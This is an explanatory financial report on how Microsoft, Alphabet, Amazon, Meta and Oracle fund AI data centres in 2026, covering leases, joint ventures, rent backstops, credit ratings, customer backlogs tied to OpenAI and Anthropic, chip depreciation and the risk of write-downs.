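When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, a developer usually borrows much of the money to build it and repays the loan from the rent. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, points out that developers can build a data centre only when a lender believes the tenant will pay rent for ten years or more. Lenders can easily believe this of Microsoft or Alphabet.

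A company that leases a data center pays rent instead of a large sum upfront, but it usually still buys the servers. Epoch AI puts the cost per gigawatt at $14 billion for the site and $30 billion for the hardware, so leasing removes at most about a third of the upfront cost.

### Meta's Hyperion joint venture

A joint venture is a company with two or more owners. A hyperscaler can use one to raise outside money for a data centre while keeping a stake and renting the whole site. Meta did this in October 2025 with its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Funds run by Blue Owl, an American investment firm, own 80% of the venture, and Meta owns 20%.

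Meta put the cost of the buildings and their long-lasting power, cooling and network equipment at about $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds raised much of their share by selling bonds to the investment manager PIMCO and other investors. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth more than its share required at that stage, so it received about $3 billion in cash when the deal closed.

Meta's 20% share of the Hyperion joint venture comes to $5.4 billion, compared with the $27 billion it would have needed to build the site alone. The $27 billion does not include servers, which would cost about $48 billion more, based on Epoch AI's figures. The joint venture therefore pays for only a little over a third of a working data centre, and Meta still has to pay for the rest.

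Meta pays the bondholders indirectly. From 2029, it owes the venture about $3.1 billion a year in rent, which the venture uses to pay investors. The rent for the first four-year term covers less than half of what the site costs to build, so the bondholders also rely on Meta's residual value guarantee.

If Meta left after that term and the campus were worth $18 billion, for example, Meta would pay the venture about $10 billion to make up the guaranteed $28 billion, even if the venture could find another tenant. The bonds therefore depend largely on Meta's credit, even though Meta did not issue them.

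The arrangement probably costs Meta more than borrowing the money directly would. A 20-year loan of $27 billion at 5.5% would cost about $2.3 billion a year, some $0.8 billion less than the rent. The rent also has to cover interest during construction and a profit for Blue Owl's funds, though Meta should get some of that profit back as a part-owner. In return for the higher cost, Meta gets the right to leave and keeps most of the construction cost out of its capex.

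### Supplier financing and customer prepayments

Oracle expects its suppliers and customers, as well as investors, to help finance its spending. In supplier financing, also called vendor financing, a supplier delivers equipment now and the buyer pays later. For instance, Oracle could receive servers in 2027 and pay for them over several years from the fees customers pay to use them.

Under US accounting rules, a payment made long after delivery generally counts as repaying debt instead of capex. Oracle's free cash flow can therefore look better than if it had paid for the servers on delivery.

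Some customers will also provide their own hardware for Oracle to install and run. This saves Oracle the cost of the chips, but it presumably earns less from these customers because it is not renting chips to them.

Other customers will pay in advance. If a customer pays $1 billion in 2027 for computing it will use in 2028, Oracle's cash from operations rises by $1 billion in 2027. In 2028 Oracle records the revenue but receives no new cash for it, while still paying for electricity and staff. Alphabet also receives advance payments. Its deferred revenue, money customers have paid for things they have not yet received, added $2.6 billion to its cash in the third quarter.

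### How do Alphabet's backstops work?

A backstop is a promise to pay what another party owes if that party doesn't. Alphabet uses backstops to help smaller companies rent data centres, mainly to sell more of its TPU chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as the way Google sells the chips.

In many of the deals, a developer such as Hut 8 or TeraWulf, both former cryptocurrency miners, builds the data centre. Fluidstack, a cloud start-up, leases it, fills it with TPUs and rents the computing power to Anthropic. A lender might hesitate to rely on 15 years of rent from Fluidstack, so Alphabet promises to cover the rent if Fluidstack can't. The developer can then borrow more cheaply.

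If a tenant defaults, Alphabet has to pay the rent and, in some deals, the electricity bill. It can use the data centre itself or sublet it. In some circumstances, it can also make a termination payment to end the backstop.

Alphabet had $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees at the end of September 2026. That total covers data centre rent, guarantees that help power companies order equipment with long delivery times, and backstops that Alphabet has promised but not yet signed. The note on commitments in its 2025 annual report gives a maximum of $5.7 billion, but this covers only the power company guarantees, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much the total grew in nine months.

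| $ billion | End of 2025 | End of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantees for power equipment | 5.7 | 22.8 |
| Signed backstops on data centre leases | 16.9 | 48.0 |
| Total signed | 22.6 | 70.8 |
| Lease backstops promised but not yet signed | — | 27.7 |
| Total | — | 98.5 |

On a like-for-like basis, the signed total roughly tripled. The lease backstops grew fastest in the first half of the year, reaching $43.8 billion by the end of June, then rose by only about $4 billion over the summer. They will probably grow faster again, given the $27.7 billion of promised backstops.

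The totals are the most Alphabet could have to pay, but it expects to pay far less. At the end of June, it valued the $43.8 billion of lease backstops at $815 million, or about 2% of the maximum. To see how the value can be so low, suppose Alphabet guarantees rent of $100 million a year for 15 years, or $1.5 billion. The tenant fails after five years, and Alphabet sublets the building for $70 million a year. It loses $30 million a year for the remaining ten years, or $300 million. If there is a 10% chance of this happening, the expected loss is $30 million, which is 2% of $1.5 billion.

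The estimate depends on Alphabet finding a new tenant at a good rent, which would be hard if many AI companies failed at once. In the example, Alphabet would lose $1 billion if it could not sublet the building at all.

Alphabet's executives think the risk is well worth taking. The company estimates internally that future TPU sales will bring in far more than it might owe on the leases, according to people familiar with its decisions, cited by The Information and relayed by 张. Some developers have also given Alphabet warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price and would be worth more if the developers did well.

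The backstops can also make Alphabet's sales and its risks depend on the same customer. Alphabet holds a minority stake in Crux AI, its computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Rijo reported that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux, and Alphabet has promised Crux $10 billion of backstops. If Crux failed, Alphabet could lose its investment and a large customer, and have to pay rent on Crux's buildings. Alphabet could absorb the loss, because the contract is only about 3% of its backlog.

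### Can Oracle stop raising money?

In October 2026, Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, told investors that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of the 2028 financial year, which runs from December 2027 to May 2028. Oracle expects free cash flow of more than $30 billion the following year as capital spending falls, according to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive* (2026). The company also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional capital through its 2030 financial year. Its shares rose more than 8% that day.

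Oracle reached the $20 billion limit within a week. About half the money came from the shares it sold at $116 and half from bonds, which pay interest ranging from 7% on the shortest to 8.65% on the longest. The bonds will cost Oracle about $777 million a year. Refinancing old debt does not count toward the limit, which applies only to money from capital markets, so Oracle can still owe more to its suppliers.

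Oracle's plan looks feasible for the current financial year. Oracle sold $20 billion of shares over the summer and raised $20 billion in November, which together nearly cover the $42 billion deficit that S&P forecast. It will then have to fund the second half of 2027 from its existing cash, supplier financing and customer payments. In a statement on 20 November, Oracle said it was "fully funded for this investment cycle" and that the supplier financing was already in place.

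The later targets are harder to judge. Oracle expects revenue of more than $90 billion in its 2027 financial year and more than $225 billion in 2030, which would require growth of about 36% a year. S&P estimated in July that OpenAI accounted for around half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog. If OpenAI paid late or bought less, Oracle would still owe rent and equipment payments and would probably have to break its promise not to raise more money.

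### How do the rating agencies see the five companies?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P's highest rating is AAA. Ratings of BBB− or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative grade, or junk. Many investors limit how much junk debt they hold, so a company that loses its investment-grade rating usually has to pay more to borrow.

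| Company | S&P rating | Latest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | AAA | — |
| Alphabet | AA+ | — |
| Amazon | AA | — |
| Meta | AA− | Outlook cut from stable to negative in October 2026 |
| Oracle | BBB− | Rating cut from BBB in July 2026, with a stable outlook |

The ratings for Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon are as of July. A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating if things do not improve. For Meta, S&P is watching leverage, which is debt divided by annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. It expects Meta's leverage to pass 1.0, the limit for its current rating, as early as 2027, up from about 0.1 in 2025. The increase comes largely from data centre leases, which S&P counts as debt.

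Leverage of 1.0 would still be modest for most companies, and Meta's credit rating could fall several notches and remain investment grade. Meta also argues that its AI spending is already paying off through stronger engagement and better returns for advertisers.

Oracle has no such margin. S&P downgraded it in July to one step above junk, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). Moody's rates Oracle slightly higher. In November, it confirmed the company's rating at Baa2, equivalent to BBB on S&P's scale, but kept a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026).

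Some critics think even the lower rating is generous. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argues that S&P can reasonably give a company time to prove its business model, but that the numbers also have to make sense. Bond investors seem to share some of these doubts. *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they were already pricing Oracle's debt closer to junk in July.

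The rating agencies may not know about all of the companies' debt. Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said it was "safe to assume" that there was more debt than S&P could see (Jones, 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). He was thinking of deals in which hyperscalers in effect guarantee data centres or smaller AI companies without reporting it. He saw no need to change any ratings at the time, but S&P lowered its outlook on Meta less than two weeks later.

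### Are their finances strained?

One view is that very profitable companies are simply borrowing to build, as railways and power companies have always done. Moody's put the five companies' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026. That is about 14 months of cash flow, based on the $644 billion a year that Moody's calculated for the five plus CoreWeave. In July, Moody's called hyperscalers' balance sheets among the most robust in the corporate world and saw no imminent threat to their investment-grade ratings.

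The debt looks more worrying given how fast it is growing and what it excludes. By the same measure, it grew by nearly a third in six months, from about $586 billion at the end of 2025. That measure excludes $2.8 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, which KBRA considers an increasingly important part of judging the companies' credit. S&P expects the five companies and SpaceX to spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and other AI-related capital spending between 2025 and 2030, and to have negative free cash flow until at least 2027.

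Even if Alphabet cancelled every order it is free to cancel, it probably couldn't cut spending enough to return to funding everything from its own cash within a year. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion. That figure would have been about $18 billion if capex had been the same as a year earlier, but Alphabet has already committed to $213.4 billion of purchases due within 12 months, more than the $179.5 billion in cash its operations generated over the past year.

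Borrowing reduces Alphabet's flexibility more than it endangers the company. Even $127 billion of debt would be less than nine months of its cash from operations, and it can still borrow easily. The same seems true of Microsoft and Amazon, which also have high credit ratings. Meta's position is weaker because S&P expects it to run deficits for three years, but it can borrow against a very profitable advertising business. Oracle's finances are clearly strained. It is paying 7% or more on new bonds, has sold about $30 billion of shares since June and depends on continued payments from one loss-making customer, OpenAI.

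## Can the spending earn a return?

Contracts with customers are the strongest evidence that the spending will earn a return. In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had a combined backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) of about $2.5 trillion. That is slightly more than their commitments in the October count, which were roughly $2.4 trillion.

Only part of the backlog can go toward the AI commitments, because it also has to pay for staff, electricity and equipment the companies already own, and Microsoft's includes ordinary business software. Many of the contracts are much shorter than the leases. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) puts the average time left on contracts at 2.3 years for Microsoft and 6.1 years for Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A company with a 20-year lease will have to renew its contracts or find new customers several times. On the other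 hand, the backlog leaves out customers who pay as they go.

Alphabet's near-term demand looks solid. Just over 55% of Google Cloud's backlog is due within two years, or about $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $30.7 billion, an annual rate of $123 billion, so the contracts it has already signed would raise revenue by about a quarter if it can deliver the capacity.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

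Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, account for roughly two fifths of the backlog. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Backlog | Contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 677 | About 295 (OpenAI 250, Anthropic at least 45) | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | About 300 (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Amazon | About 578 | About 248 (Anthropic at least 110, OpenAI most of the rest) | 43% |
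| Alphabet | 561 | At least 121 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| All four | About 2,480 | About 964 | 39% |

Oracle's backlog figure (Moadel, 2026, *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B*) is probably from the end of August, and the other backlog figures are from the end of September. The OpenAI amounts and Amazon's total come from a tracker described in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The tracker counts contracts at face value, including optional maximums, so the shares are only estimates. Some may be too high because OpenAI and Anthropic have already used part of the capacity. OpenAI's estimated share of Oracle's backlog is close to S&P's July estimate of around half.

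The estimate of Anthropic's share of Alphabet's backlog may be too low. Anthropic plans to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU computing from Google between 2028 and 2031, on top of its minimum. If the backlog already includes those purchases, Anthropic accounts for 44% to 48% of it, similar to the two AI companies' share of the backlog at the other three.

Investors seem aware of this dependence. On 8 October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had thought. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% that day and CoreWeave's 8%. Both companies rent computing power to AI developers, though other news may have contributed to the falls.

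### How firm are those contracts?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its main obligations before it went public in November 2026. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud capacity, whether or not it uses it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

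Anthropic can end the contract if Microsoft seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A cloud company earns revenue from a customer's commitment only after it delivers working servers, and Microsoft said in October that some of the computing capacity it rents from other firms was arriving late.

OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. Outsiders therefore cannot check the promises behind much of Oracle's and Microsoft's backlogs.

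### Where will Meta's return come from?

Meta rents out little computing power, so it has no comparable backlog. Most of its revenue comes from advertising in its apps. To earn a return, it has to show people more advertisements, charge more for each one or build new products that make money.

Meta has the advantage of not depending on one or two AI companies to pay its bills. But no advertiser has promised to pay for a data centre for the next ten years, and the return is hard to measure. If better recommendations and ordinary growth together raise advertising revenue by 15%, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase came from the new servers.

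Alphabet faces the same difficulty with the servers it uses for search. Pichai said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But search revenue growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. People can use AI features more without Alphabet earning proportionately more from them.

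### Is Alphabet funding its own customer?

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends money on the supplier's products. Alphabet, for example, first invested $300 million in Anthropic in 2023, has since raised the total to $13.3 billion, and has promised up to $30 billion more (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX just handed Google the biggest profit quarter*). As part of the arrangement, Anthropic agreed to buy at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud.

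Alphabet also profits on paper when Anthropic becomes more valuable. In the second quarter of 2026, it booked $99 billion of gains on its shareholdings, mostly in Anthropic and SpaceX. After tax, the gains added $77.1 billion to its net income, more than two thirds of the $112.1 billion total. In the third quarter, it booked a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings.

These swings are weak evidence of whether data centres earn a return. Without them, Alphabet would have earned about $2.85 a share in the second quarter and $2.67 in the third, instead of the reported $9.11 and $2.12. Unrealised gains also don't provide cash to buy chips.

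An example shows why the arrangement worries critics. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a start-up, which spends it all on the cloud company's computing. The cloud company gets its cash back and reports $10 billion of revenue. If its operating margin is 36%, about the same as Google Cloud's, it spends $6.4 billion to provide the computing. It has in effect paid $6.4 billion for a stake in the start-up, and the revenue will stop unless the start-up finds money elsewhere.

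Roytburg points out that Alphabet's investment can also help raise Anthropic's valuation, and Alphabet then books the increase as profit. Robert Willens, a tax and accounting consultant, said it was "interesting that they're able to control or influence the value" of their own asset.

Anthropic's stock market listing weakens the objection about its valuation, because outside investors now set the price every day. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price, and the company's value briefly exceeded $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Before the listing, values depended more on estimates. Cape Fear Advisors' November instalment of *Adding it Up* (2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion.

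The money is still hard to follow through the suppliers' accounts. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four appear in both sides' filings. Neither Alphabet's stake in Anthropic nor its cloud contract is among the four.

Alphabet's money could pay for only part of what Anthropic has promised to buy. Even if Alphabet invested the full $43.3 billion and Anthropic spent it all on Google Cloud, it would cover 36% of the $121.3 billion minimum. It would cover 16% to 18% of the total with the planned TPU purchases included. Other investors or Anthropic's customers have to provide the rest.

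### Can the AI companies pay from their own revenue?

Payments from Anthropic's customers already exceed its computing bill. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. Its quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic could therefore have paid for its third-quarter computing without any money from Alphabet, which is the best reply to the charge of circular financing. Some of its customers may be start-ups spending investors' money, but that would be a less direct form of circularity.

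OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to a source who spoke to Reuters (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Annualised revenue usually means one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier.

The difference arose mostly because investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners in its revenue and OpenAI does not. OpenAI expects to reach an annual revenue rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. If that target uses OpenAI's own definition of revenue, OpenAI would have to grow its revenue by about 40% in three months.

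Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend far more than they earn now. Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. That total had risen to $900.9 billion by the time the company listed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The AIStockWire tracker lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts, or about 15 years of revenue at $50 billion a year.

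Anthropic should be able to meet its near-term commitments. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

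Anthropic's revenue needs to grow to cover its commitments in the later years. If the company spread the remaining $826 billion evenly over nine years, it would pay about $92 billion a year. It spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. To keep that share steady, it would need about $158 billion of annual revenue, or 2.3 times the current rate. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, so it could reach that level within a year even if growth slowed a lot. But growth was already down from 144% in the previous quarter, and computing costs are rising faster than revenue.

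Anthropic blamed part of the increase in costs on short-term computing capacity, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. It reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, although this included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. OpenAI's finances are harder to judge without similar accounts, which is a particular problem for Oracle.

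### What would a $100 billion site have to earn?

A data centre has to recover its purchase cost before the equipment wears out or loses its value. In an illustrative case, a $100 billion site has $60 billion of chips that last five years and $40 billion of buildings and power equipment that last 15, and its owner wants a return of 10% a year. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up about 68% of the cost, somewhat more than the 60% assumed here for chips.

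The site must earn the same amount each year as the repayments on a loan at 10% interest:

Chips: $60 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1/1.10⁵) ≈ $15.8 billion

Buildings and power equipment: $40 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1/1.10¹⁵) ≈ $5.3 billion

The total is about $21 billion a year before running costs. The life of the chips makes a big difference to the result:

| Life of the chips | Needed for chips, $ billion a year | Needed for the rest, $ billion a year | Total, $ billion a year |
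| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 34.6 | 5.3 | 39.8 |
| 3 years | 24.1 | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| 5 years | 15.8 | 5.3 | 21.1 |
| 6 years | 13.8 | 5.3 | 19.0 |

At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, $100 billion would buy about 2.3 gigawatts of data center capacity. Renting out that computing power could bring in $23 billion to $30 billion a year, based on the Dwarkesh Podcast's figure of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. Electricity would cost $1.3 billion to $3 billion a year.

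If the chips last five years, the site roughly breaks even at the lowest rent in that range and earns a good surplus at the highest. If they last three years, it falls short of a 10% return even at the highest rent. Staff and maintenance costs would reduce the return further.

The same arithmetic gives a rough target for each company. If its chips last five years, Meta would need about $30 billion a year in extra revenue, or 12% of its annualized second-quarter revenue, to justify the $140 billion of capex that S&P expects in 2026. That excludes running costs, and next year's spending will need another increase. Savings would also count, for example if AI reduced the cost of writing software.

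Alphabet's capex is likely to rise from about $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Earning a return on the 2027 spending alone would require about $63 billion a year of new revenue. Google Cloud's annualized revenue grew by about $62 billion in the year to the third quarter. Alphabet would therefore have to repeat its best year of cloud growth to earn that return, unless search and its other businesses provide part of it.

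### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He wrote on X that Nvidia's products have a cycle of two to three years, so it made no sense for companies to assume their servers would last longer. He estimated that they would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

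The companies use longer schedules. In 2025, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five that year, citing the faster pace of AI development.

The depreciation schedule affects reported profit immediately. If a company spreads the cost of $60 billion of chips over six years, it records $10 billion a year. If it uses three years instead, it records $20 billion a year, so profit before tax is $10 billion lower in each of the first three years and $10 billion higher in each of the next three. The company pays the same cash for the chips either way. But if the chips become worthless after three years, a company using the six-year schedule will have to reverse $30 billion of reported profit.

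Even with a new product every two years, an owner will keep running an old chip as long as its rent is higher than the cost of electricity and upkeep. At the rents and electricity prices above, electricity is at most about 13% of the rent, so rents could fall a long way before it made sense to switch the servers off. The owner could still fail to recover what it paid for them.

Evidence from the rental market is mixed. In June 2025, roughly three years after Nvidia announced its H100 chips, Amazon cut its standard price for renting them by about 44%, but the chips were still earning money.

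Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of the company's A100 chips, which date from 2020. He also said CoreWeave had found a new customer for a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. One batch is weak evidence about the whole market, and CoreWeave owns many older chips, so it benefits if people believe they hold their value.

The shortage in 2026 probably helped older chips keep their value. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term capacity, and Meta planned to keep some older data centres open. Under these conditions, Burry's estimate that chips have a useful life of two to three years looks too short.

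The answer could change if power becomes scarcer than chips. Epoch AI estimates that chips become 40% more energy efficient each year. At that rate, a chip released in five years would do more than five times as much work with the same electricity as one released today. A company with spare power could run both, but one that has run out of power would earn more by replacing its old chips.

Even with a five-year life, assuming steady income can be too optimistic. Suppose the rent on the $60 billion of chips falls by 20% a year. To earn 10% over five years, the chips would have to bring in $22.6 billion in the first year, falling to $9.3 billion in the fifth, instead of a steady $15.8 billion a year. A site that barely covers its costs in the first year would then lose money over its life. The return depends more on how quickly rents fall than on the useful life used in the accounts.

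### Gartner's warning

The research firm Gartner (2026) warned in October that if companies keep spending at their current pace, over $3.5 trillion of their AI infrastructure could be at risk of write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down reduces an asset's recorded value when the owner no longer expects to recover that value.

Gartner expects worldwide AI capex of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, reaching nearly $2 trillion a year by 2030. Hong (2026) writes in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover that spending and its financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to receive no more than $3.6 trillion from business and consumer AI, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion. Cooter (2026) writes in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that the consultancy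 Bain reached similar findings in a recent report.

The forecast also separates what people pay for AI from what data centre owners receive. Gartner estimates that no more than 30% of revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will count towards the return on infrastructure, because companies that sell models and applications keep much of the rest. Hong puts total revenue from these products and services at $4.4 trillion "by 2030". That is probably for 2030 alone, since 30% of it is $1.3 trillion, much less than the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects over the whole period.

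Much of the gap seems to come from the 2030 deadline. The $8.5 trillion requirement is higher than the total capex, so it appears to include nearly all of the spending, even on data centres that open at the end of the decade. A site finished in December 2030 would add its full cost to the total but earn almost no revenue before the deadline, although its chips might earn money until 2035 and its buildings until 2045.

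Applying the method from the $100 billion example gives a very different result. The calculation assumes AI capex of $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026, and $1.1 trillion, $1.3 trillion, $1.6 trillion and $2 trillion in the next four years, for Gartner's total of $7.5 trillion. It also assumes that each year's equipment starts earning the following year, the chips last five years and the owners want Gartner's 12% return. The owners would then need about $3.2 trillion by the end of 2030, or $3.3 trillion to $3.6 trillion with electricity.

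That is about what Gartner expects them to earn. If their chips last three years, they would need $3.8 trillion before electricity costs. So Gartner's forecast doesn't necessarily mean the spending will be failing by 2030, but it leaves almost no room for error.

A 12% return would be hardest to sustain in 2031. On the same assumptions, with chips that last five years, owners would need about $1.6 trillion in revenue that year. If they took in $1.3 trillion in 2030, revenue would have to rise by more than 20% in a year. This fits Gartner's view that they won't reach a 12% return before the end of 2032.

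The $3.5 trillion is best read as the amount at risk, not a forecast of losses. In the example, companies would have charged about $2 trillion of the cost against profits by the end of 2030, leaving equipment worth about $5.4 trillion on their books. Writing off $3.5 trillion would cut that value by nearly two thirds. If revenue disappointed, companies would probably slow their spending well before 2030, which would reduce the amount at risk.

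Gartner counts AI spending by every provider, including smaller cloud firms that have no other large business to support them. It considers those firms more exposed than Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Advertising gains at Meta may also fall outside Gartner's measure of AI revenue. Gartner's warning therefore applies less directly to the five companies in the October count, except perhaps Oracle, than the size of the numbers suggests.

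### What do current profits show?

The strongest evidence against Gartner's warning is that the cloud businesses are growing quickly and are very profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 39% at AWS, 48% at Microsoft's cloud service Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. AWS had an operating margin of 38.7%. Google Cloud's margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year, and its operating profit roughly tripled, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion.

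All three cloud companies also told investors they were short of capacity. Amazon said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it. If companies had built far ahead of demand, they would probably have idle servers and falling margins by now.

Investors were less impressed by Alphabet's results, and its shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading, partly because growth in search slowed. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted by Gerut, thought investors were punishing Alphabet for using shareholders' money to build, which he called "a 'how do we pay for it' problem not a 'nobody wants it' problem".

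Lango seems right about present demand, but current profits overstate the return because they come mostly from equipment the companies bought earlier, when they were spending much less. Alphabet's quarterly capital spending more than doubled in a year, from $24 billion to $51.4 billion. A company deducts little of that cost from profit until the equipment is in use.

Suppose Alphabet's $200 billion of capex for 2026 is split 60–40 between chips and everything else, as at the $100 billion site, and Alphabet spreads the cost of the chips over six years and the rest over 15. That capex would add about $25 billion a year to costs, more than half of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter operating profit. Search and YouTube would bear some of that cost, but Google Cloud would still need a lot more revenue to keep its margin.

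Customers pay more when computing capacity is scarce, so the companies' margins may fall once new data centres open. The equipment already running appears to earn a good return, but the return on equipment still on order will depend on how much demand remains when supply catches up.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper?

Falling prices have not yet stopped AI revenue from growing. Anthropic's revenue rose by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts on new models and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. Without them, the same growth in use would have added about $6 billion, so lower prices took away only about a tenth of the increase. They probably also caused some of the growth in use.

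Falling prices can raise or lower a data centre's revenue, depending on why they fall. Suppose better software lets a server answer three times as many questions, and the price of each answer halves. If the server stays busy, it earns 50% more than before. If a price war halves the price without any gain in efficiency, the same server earns half as much.

Cheaper AI can also reduce the number of servers needed. If each answer takes a third of the computing, use has to triple to keep the same servers busy. So far use has grown quickly enough, as the capacity shortages show. But a company that signs a 20-year lease is betting that people will keep finding new uses for AI fast enough to offset the drop in computing per answer.

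A price war among AI developers would cut the developers' profits before it hurt the cloud companies. Anthropic would still owe them the minimum payments in its contracts if it had to charge its customers less. It spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from about 48 cents in the second. That spending lifts the cloud companies' sales now, but they can't keep taking a larger share of their customers' revenue forever.

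## What happens if the capacity is not needed?

A company with more AI capacity than it needs can delay deliveries, find its own uses for the capacity, sublet it, renegotiate the contract, pay to end the contract, or write down the asset. Shareholders usually bear most of the loss, but several of these options also hurt suppliers, landlords or lenders.

| Option | Main cost to the company | Who else can lose |
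| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay deliveries | Little if it has not yet ordered, otherwise fees or rent on an idle site | Chip suppliers, whose sales come later |
| Use the capacity itself | The income customers would have paid | Cloud firms it stops renting from |
| Sublet | The gap between its own rent and the subtenant's | Other landlords, if rents fall |
| Renegotiate | A concession, such as a longer contract | The supplier or landlord, and sometimes its lenders |
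| Pay to leave | A termination fee or a payment under a guarantee | Landlords, lenders and power companies, if the payment is too small |
| Write down the asset | Lower profit and net worth | Usually nobody but shareholders |

The big cloud companies have not yet had to try these options during a glut of AI capacity. In most recent cases, the problem was missing power, ageing chips or a change of plans, and other customers often wanted the capacity. The terms would be worse in a slump, when many companies would be trying to get out of their commitments at once.

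### Delaying deliveries

Companies can most easily delay equipment they have not yet ordered. To reach Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 capex, the five companies would still have to order at least $760 billion of buildings and equipment, but they could order less. They also try not to buy too many processors far in advance, according to a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant that Advisor Perspectives republished. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in the summer that the company could slow these purchases if demand weakened. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital."

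Memory orders are much harder to delay, because suppliers usually require deposits or financial guarantees. By April 2026, the storage maker Sandisk had at least $42 billion of commitments from three customers. At the end of June, multi-year purchase agreements tied up almost $11 billion of Meta's cash, some of it until 2030. Meta has not said whether these agreements are for memory.

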